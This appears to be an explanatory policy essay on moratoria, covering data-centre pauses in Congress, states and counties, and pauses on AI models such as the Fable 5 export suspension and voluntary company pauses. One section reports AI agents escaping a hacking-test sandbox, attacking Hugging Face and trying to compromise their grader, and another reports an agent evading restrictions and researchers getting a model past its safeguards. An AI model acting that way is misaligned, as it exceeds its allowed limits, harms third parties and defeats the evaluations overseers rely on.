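Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, provides the best evidence of a legislator wanting a moratorium as leverage. In June 2026 he called for a national moratorium. A month later he told E&E News that he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and that if those failed, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real". *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) calls the threat a "cudgel". Pallone contrasted his approach with that of New York, where the governor imposed a moratorium first and is now writing the rules.

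Such a threat works only if companies believe it. At the time, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said that a moratorium was not a position he had articulated, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said his caucus had not told anyone to stop building data centres. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on Pallone's own committee, did not support one.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, a milder law, came close to passing without any moratorium. It would have directed state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House passed it 417 to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a 57 to 43 vote. Critics called it symbolic because it would have required states only to consider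 the standard, not to adopt it. Democrats were about to be stronger, and in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, people who expect to be stronger later have reason to refuse a mild rule now.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. On November 17, current and incoming House Democrats held a press conference to urge passage of the moratorium bill (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls how bills reach the House floor.

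The bill is still unlikely to become law. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even if every Senate Democrat voted for it, they would be four votes short of 60. President Trump, who has pushed for more data centres, could also veto it, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber.

Days after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner report that appears on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. That condition is far less demanding than Sanders's, since it concerns only electricity bills.

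Hawley and Sanders could therefore vote for the same moratorium and then disagree about the law that ends it. If neither would accept the other's terms, construction would stay halted for longer than either had intended. Such a disagreement is one of the likelier reasons for a temporary measure to persist. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), doubts that the coalition would agree even on a moratorium. He says that people demanding accountability from the industry are not necessarily prepared to halt construction nationally.

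Smaller federal limits are more plausible. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed banning data centres on public land. Chellie Pingree of Maine, who spoke at the November press conference, is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. She could try to add a one-year ban to the department's spending bill as a rider, as coastal legislators did for offshore drilling. If Congress passed the bill with the rider, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the ban.

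### Governors and state legislatures

State governments have moved faster than Congress, mostly because governors can withhold permits without a vote.

| State | What it stopped | Stated end | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts | Up to one year from July 2026 | In force |
| Texas | Approvals for grid connections | Completion of a state audit | Expired in November |
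| Oregon | Use of state land, then air and water permits | July 2027 | In force |
| Maine | New data centres | Never began | Governor vetoed the bill |
| New Mexico | New large data centres | When rules are in place; legislators are discussing 18 months | Planned for January 2027 |

#### New York and Maine

New York's legislature passed its own bill on June 4, 2026, almost six weeks before Governor Hochul signed her narrower order. The bill combines a one-year moratorium with permanent rules. Utilities would have to put large data centres in a separate customer class, so that regulators could set rates for them without charging households for their costs. The bill also provides for energy efficiency goals and benefits for host communities. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul in early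 December.

The bill is a poor fit for the price of reentry argument because the legislature wrote the rules before any moratorium had begun. If Hochul signs it, the year-long pause will have contributed very little to those rules. Her order fits better because it starts with a pause and a study and leaves the rules for later. It also expires whether or not the study is finished, as the state's moratorium on cryptocurrency mining did.

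Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide data-centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in the spring. Adelson reports that she relied partly on the argument that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue.

#### Oregon and Texas

Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon came close to making the "price of reentry" argument. At a rally on September 8, 2026, she backed a halt on new data centres until the state could be sure of getting them "on our terms". The same day she stopped state agencies from selling or leasing land for data centres, but her office said the state had no authority to impose a general moratorium, according to JPR's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

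A month later, on October 9, she directed the environmental agency to issue no air or water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July. Most large data centres cannot operate without those permits, so the directive amounts to a statewide halt even though she lacks the power to declare one. In her letter, quoted in KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), she says the pause will give her time to consider an advisory committee's recommendations and leave "space" for reforms in the 2027 legislative session.

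The July end date gives companies a reason to wait, but Kotek could extend the pause, and campaigners want it to last three years. The order on state land has also unintentionally affected other businesses. D'Attaray (2026) reports in *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* that the state transport department paused 20 applications for fibre-optic cables.

In Texas, Governor Abbott's freeze on grid approvals expired in November. FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* reports that his elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, plans a new statewide moratorium in January, which would leave developers who had counted on the expiry only about two months between freezes. Because an election can bring a new moratorium soon after the last one expires, companies should be willing to concede more in exchange for permanent rules.

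#### A moratorium that might weaken the rules

In New Mexico, some of the first supporters of a moratorium fear that it will lead to weaker regulation. When State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and three colleagues proposed a moratorium in July 2026, other legislators told them it was "dead on arrival". By December, the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause large projects on her first day in office, and Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee, also supported a moratorium.

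Small had earlier backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data-centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Lara Cadena told KRWG that such supporters were "co-opting those efforts to dilute them" (*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026). Small replied that he was responding to his constituents' worries about water and electricity prices. One of Lara Cadena's co-sponsors said she hoped the converts were sincere.

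Lara Cadena's worry holds in Romer and Rosenthal's model, whether or not she is right about Small. If House leaders who favour data centres draft the rules, members who want the moratorium to end may accept weak rules.

### Local moratoria

Cities and counties have adopted far more moratoria than states have. In March 2026, Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoria on data centres. By August, local governments had passed over 530 laws to ban or restrict data centres, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes permanent bans and zoning limits, but local restrictions are increasing. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that in one week of September, eight more places approved moratoria and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's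 first permanent ban.

Most of these moratoria are short, partly because many states cap their length. The median length Bommarito found was a year. Denton, Texas, chose 90 days in late 2026, and Memphis chose a short pause after considering a full year, according to BDCnetwork's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). Aurora, Colorado, stopped reviewing applications across much of the city on November 23. Its moratorium ends on September 30, 2027, or when the city adopts new land-use rules, whichever comes first.

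Nobody appears to have published a full count of how local moratoria end. Judging by Bommarito's figures, officials had extended at most about one in six by April 2026, and that share will rise as more reach their end dates. Some of the others had lapsed or been replaced by permanent rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes most local moratoria as pauses while officials write standards. Most may therefore end in permanent rules, but the description covers only their purpose, not yet their results.

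Developers have begun to sue. The WilmerHale alert, which Mondaq republished, describes three cases:

- In Hill County, Texas, the developer dropped its $100 million suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees after the county rescinded its moratorium.
- In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company says it had spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed that the zoning allowed it. It argues that a later moratorium cannot take away that right.
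- In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that community opposition alone is not the "current and immediate threat" that state law requires for an emergency moratorium. At a hearing in July the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was preventing.

These suits limit the terms a county can demand for reentry. A small county facing a $100 million claim may give up its moratorium even if it has a reasonable chance of winning. The Chatham case could have wider effects. A ruling for the company would exempt the projects furthest along, whose developers have the most to lose and are therefore the most likely to accept strict terms.

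A slow public debate also gives companies time to apply before a moratorium begins. Aurora's council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. Hours before the November moratorium took effect, Microsoft applied to build a data centre of about 385,000 square feet, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

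### What a moratorium buys, and what it costs

Advocates want time for decisions such as who pays for the extra power. Cornell University researchers found in *Nature Energy* that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices unevenly, with the heaviest burden on poorer rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Each project approved under the existing rules may add to the costs that new rules are meant to prevent.

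It is less clear how much time officials need. Jackson and Bernard list 17 guides that governments, researchers and campaign groups have published, several of which include model zoning rules that a county could adapt. A county board might still need a few months for hearings and a legal review, but a moratorium of several years would be harder to justify by saying that nobody knows what rules to write.

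Some proposals would let companies build if they met set conditions themselves. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium that officials would lift only for projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, do not pollute and involve no secret agreements. A developer could build as soon as it met those conditions, whereas under Sanders's bill even the most careful developer would have to wait for Congress. Warnock's moratorium would therefore reward good conduct, and in practice it would be a permit system with a strict standard.

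The industry's main replies concern relocation and cost. The Data Center Coalition, its largest lobbying group, has warned legislators in Illinois and Colorado that developers will go to more lenient states. Adelson answers that companies deal with different state laws all the time, and that a town that loses a data centre may attract a business that employs more people. That answer is reasonable for a town with other offers, but a town with none would lose the tax revenue.

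A company that can threaten to relocate will concede less to reopen, but the threat becomes less convincing as moratoria spread. Besides Aurora, at least ten Colorado cities and counties paused data centres in 2026. A national moratorium would leave only foreign sites, and the export ban in the Sanders bill would keep American hardware out of most of them. The ban is therefore important to the bill's leverage, although companies could still look for chips made elsewhere. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania objects that the whole approach would "hand the lead in AI to China" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

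The coalition says that a national moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports the coalition's figures for 2023, when American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue. These totals cover the whole industry and the jobs at other businesses that depend on it, and existing data centres would keep running under a moratorium. The jobs most at risk are in construction and equipment supply. In Oregon, an Amazon executive said that Kotek's pause could lose the state thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment. The losses from a nine-month delay would be much smaller if the projects went ahead afterwards.

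The larger fear is that a moratorium would cause a recession, because spending on data centres now supports much of American economic growth. When a podcast host asked Sanders about this in late 2026, he replied, "Maybe they should have thought about that" before investing so much in a technology they admitted could be dangerous. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the answer as straightforward, while *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026) treats it as an admission.

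Sanders's answer does not address the people who would lose their jobs without having invested in anything. He also underrates the industry's bargaining position. If a national moratorium caused a recession, voters would blame Congress within months, and legislators might lift the moratorium before agreeing on any of his conditions.

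## Pauses on AI models

Data-centre moratoria limit AI indirectly, by restricting the buildings it depends on. A pause can also apply to AI models themselves, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether such a pause has a "price of reentry" depends largely on who decides when it ends. Campaigners can only propose terms for ending it, a government can impose terms on a company, and a company that stops its own work sets its own.

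### Four proposals for slowing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signatories wanted every developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to force a pause if developers did not stop quickly. They also wanted developers to help policymakers create "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI", along with audits, certification and legal liability for harm.

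The signatories did not make that list a condition for resuming. They asked for the new institutions "in parallel" with the six-month pause, which could have ended before any of them existed. But they also wrote that companies should develop powerful AI only once people were confident that its risks were manageable. Anyone who took that as the condition for lifting the pause was asking for a much longer stop than six months.

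No major developer paused in response to the letter, but governments still created some of the institutions it called for. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that November. In October, President Joe Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, a requirement President Trump revoked in January 2025. The letter may have helped by raising alarm, but it can't have worked by shutting developers out.

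The same group organised a shorter statement in October 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement includes no end date for the prohibition and no proposal for a new agency.

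AI companies could not end this prohibition by accepting regulation, because the condition for lifting it concerns what scientists and the public believe. The condition also leaves open who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. A determined minority of experts might keep the prohibition in force, much as a quarter of the votes can keep the whaling moratorium. Bostrom's worry about permanence applies strongly here, although the signatories never claimed that the prohibition would be brief.

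On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked Washington to support work with other countries on technical and policy tools for slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The AI blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

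This letter reverses the usual order of a moratorium, in which the activity stops before officials write the rules. If governments already had ways to check that every developer had slowed down, they would need less time to work out the terms of a pause. But those tools could themselves become lasting regulation, even without a pause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares trying to do so to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

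Even so, Amodei is not proposing a moratorium. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. He takes this idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

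He is open about wanting permanent oversight. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he asks companies to work with government "to formalize the idea of permanent embedded evaluators". In August he told critics who say that regulation protects large companies that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026).

In November, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He added audits, risk assessments and "speed limits", which would prevent AI systems from taking over the work of building their successors. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

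| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume | Oversight requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | New regulators, audits, certification and liability |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Once scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | None |
| July 2026 letter | Nothing for now | Not applicable | Tools for slowing automated AI development |
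| Amodei's essays | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | Not applicable | Permanent evaluators, audits and speed limits |

Only the 2023 letter combines a full halt with a list of new institutions, but the halt could end without them. The Sanders data-centre bill explicitly ties the end of its halt to new regulation. Amodei's essays are evidence that someone can want permanent regulation of an industry without wanting a moratorium first.

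### Sacks's offer of goodwill

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, posted his challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he wanted them to slow down without asking for anything in return. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or that they needed an approval process that would take precedence over product liability. The only benefit he offered was that slowing down would "buy goodwill for the next conversation", as quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

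Sacks is right that either company can slow down alone without anyone's permission. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", and such an agreement could be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Consumers have already sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. In practice, companies that want to slow down together therefore need some legal protection, but not necessarily an approval process.

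He argues against an approval process because companies already have enough reason to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and victims of a cyberattack could sue. This is plausible for ordinary failures but weaker for the largest ones, because a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

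Amodei's November essay partly answers the objection about liability. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says regulation should add to product liability, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. The European Union is using both regulation and liability. Constantin reports that from December 9 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not have to prove carelessness. The EU's AI Act will also apply.

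Sacks accused the companies of demanding something in return for slowing down, but Trump did not want them to slow down. He said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that the vice president found it strange for companies to be "begging the government to regulate them" and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". An offer to slow down therefore gave the companies little to bargain with at the White House, though they could still hope to win over Congress or the public.

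### The suspension of Fable 5

Three months before that exchange, the government had stopped Anthropic from selling two of its models. The company resumed sales after agreeing to terms, so the suspension came closer to a literal price of reentry than any of the proposals did.

The White House was already restricting Anthropic's products informally. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the company give more organisations access to Mythos, a model that vetted companies were using to find flaws in their software. Anthropic complied, though thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had clear legal authority. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials also began considering government review of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that some of them had mocked.

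On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on model review that gave agencies until August 1 to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified.

#### Nineteen days

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its export-control office ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5, a new model for the general public, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for specialised users. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and reportedly gave the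 company as little as 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

Anthropic said the order might have resulted from a "misunderstanding", according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), a Defensemirror.com report. The company argued that the flaw was narrow and that other models on the market could already do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the second point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not disclose a specific threat, so it is hard for outsiders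 to judge who was right.

On June 26, the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls four days later, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

According to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw, the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models and to tell the government about any malicious activity. It had also agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

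#### What Anthropic paid

Unlike the seed companies waiting for European approval in 1999, Anthropic could end its own exclusion by agreeing to terms. The exclusion had no announced end date, and Anthropic could not have escaped an American export order by moving its computers abroad. In the earlier model, both facts raise the price a firm will pay to reopen.

A pause also costs a developer more because AI models have short commercial lives. Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.1, in early September, so the nineteen-day suspension took up nearly a quarter of the time between the order and that release. A salmon farm that closed for nineteen days would lose a much smaller share of its lifetime profit.

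The government also had reasons to settle. Investors warned that the freeze was giving Chinese competitors a chance to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. That risk may be smaller than it sounds, because withholding an American model also leaves Chinese developers with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. The freeze lasted nineteen days, which is too short to show much either way, and officials who feared falling behind China may not have wanted to risk a longer one.

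The terms seem fairly mild. Anthropic already had an agreement with the Commerce Department to test models before release, and it would presumably have looked for security flaws anyway. According to an unnamed source in The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company also added a safeguard against the method that had defeated the old ones. The most significant new commitment was to coordinate with the government on future releases. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A licensing agency would describe its work that way, but Congress had not created one for AI models.

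The commitments quoted from the letter cover future models and have no end date, so they appear to outlast the suspension. The two sides negotiated in private, so outsiders cannot tell what the terms required for Fable 5.1 or whether officials have since changed them. The AZB, a minor news site, also reports that the department reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. If so, the company still has a reason to comply. But these terms bind only one company, and a later secretary could drop them without asking Congress, which makes them much weaker than a law or a published regulation.

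#### The effect on other companies

At the government's request, OpenAI also delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in June and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The June 2 order shows that the administration already wanted some kind of review before it suspended Fable 5, so the suspension cannot explain that policy. But the suspension may have made the voluntary framework feel less voluntary, because every developer had seen the government shut down a competitor's product with a few hours' notice at most. OpenAI's cooperation fits that explanation, though the company might have agreed to a limited launch anyway.

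Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amodei had been asking Congress to regulate AI since 2023, so the suspension may not be what persuaded Anthropic to accept regulation.

The Atlantic Council analysis recommends a law with public criteria for restricting a model. Before suspending one, officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

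As with the salmon farms, a guaranteed end date would limit what officials could demand. A company that expected to sell a model for six months would give up at most a sixth of its profit from the model to avoid a one-month wait, which is still a substantial price. The Fable 5 suspension lasted only 19 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The requirement for a written finding would probably have made more difference, because Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

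### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they also tried to compromise the system grading the test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios.

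OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. A few days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the models whose training it had paused.

Another agent evaded its restrictions in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October.

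Anthropic's pauses were narrower. TechRadar reports that the company stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. TechRadar complained that month that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a model it would delay as a result. OpenAI later made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so after safety tests on that model, so the decision may have had little to do with slowing the industry.

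A voluntary pause gives a regulator no leverage of its own, because the company decides both when to stop and what would make it safe to continue. The biologists who stopped some DNA experiments in 1974 were in much the same position. OpenAI made its own confidence the condition for resuming training. If officials had demanded a licensing system in return for letting training resume, OpenAI could have refused and resumed anyway, unless the officials had separate power to stop it.

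The greater risk is that these pauses will end too early. A paused company keeps paying for staff and computers while its competitors improve their models, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has met a condition as vague as being confident. Fear of another breach and the lawsuits Sacks mentioned give the company reasons to stay paused. With good enough access, embedded evaluators could at least tell the public whether a company had restarted for good reasons.

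### The rules that followed

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei writes that the accord's proposed steps are similar to his plan for embedded evaluators.

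The July attack and the incidents after it explain the accord better than the idea that OpenAI signed it to end its second pause, announced only a few days earlier. The attack and incidents gave every company a reason to reassure the public, and the accord let a president who opposed slowing down respond without new laws. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming was better safeguards, and it did not need the president's agreement to restart. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same document.

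Amodei also cites an incident, the Hugging Face attack, as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other is the growing ability of AI systems to help build their successors. He does not mention OpenAI's pause as a reason. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks before he published the essay, so the pause was no longer putting pressure on anyone.

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match, is the most concrete new oversight to follow the incidents. Evaluators were working inside Anthropic by November. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of them. That contract will probably outlast every pause of 2026, but Accenture may hesitate to criticise a company that pays it so much.

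The magazine also questions the independence of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the July attack. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Thezvi doubts that the evaluators have received the access they were promised, since companies want to protect their trade secrets. These problems are smaller for a government bank supervisor, because the bank cannot choose its supervisor or decide what the supervisor sees.

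The pauses had even less influence on state AI laws. California and New York both adopted safety laws for the largest AI developers in 2025, the year before the Hugging Face attack. Federal audits were also under discussion before the attack. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft included audits of the largest developers, along with a three-year limit on state AI laws. The later incidents may have made such rules more popular, but legislators had already written them without stopping anyone from training a model.

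Audits could still be a formality. Thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and asks who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough and what would happen if it wasn't. Amodei's principles would need a law to settle those questions. No general pause is in force, so if Congress deadlocked, companies would keep operating under today's rules.
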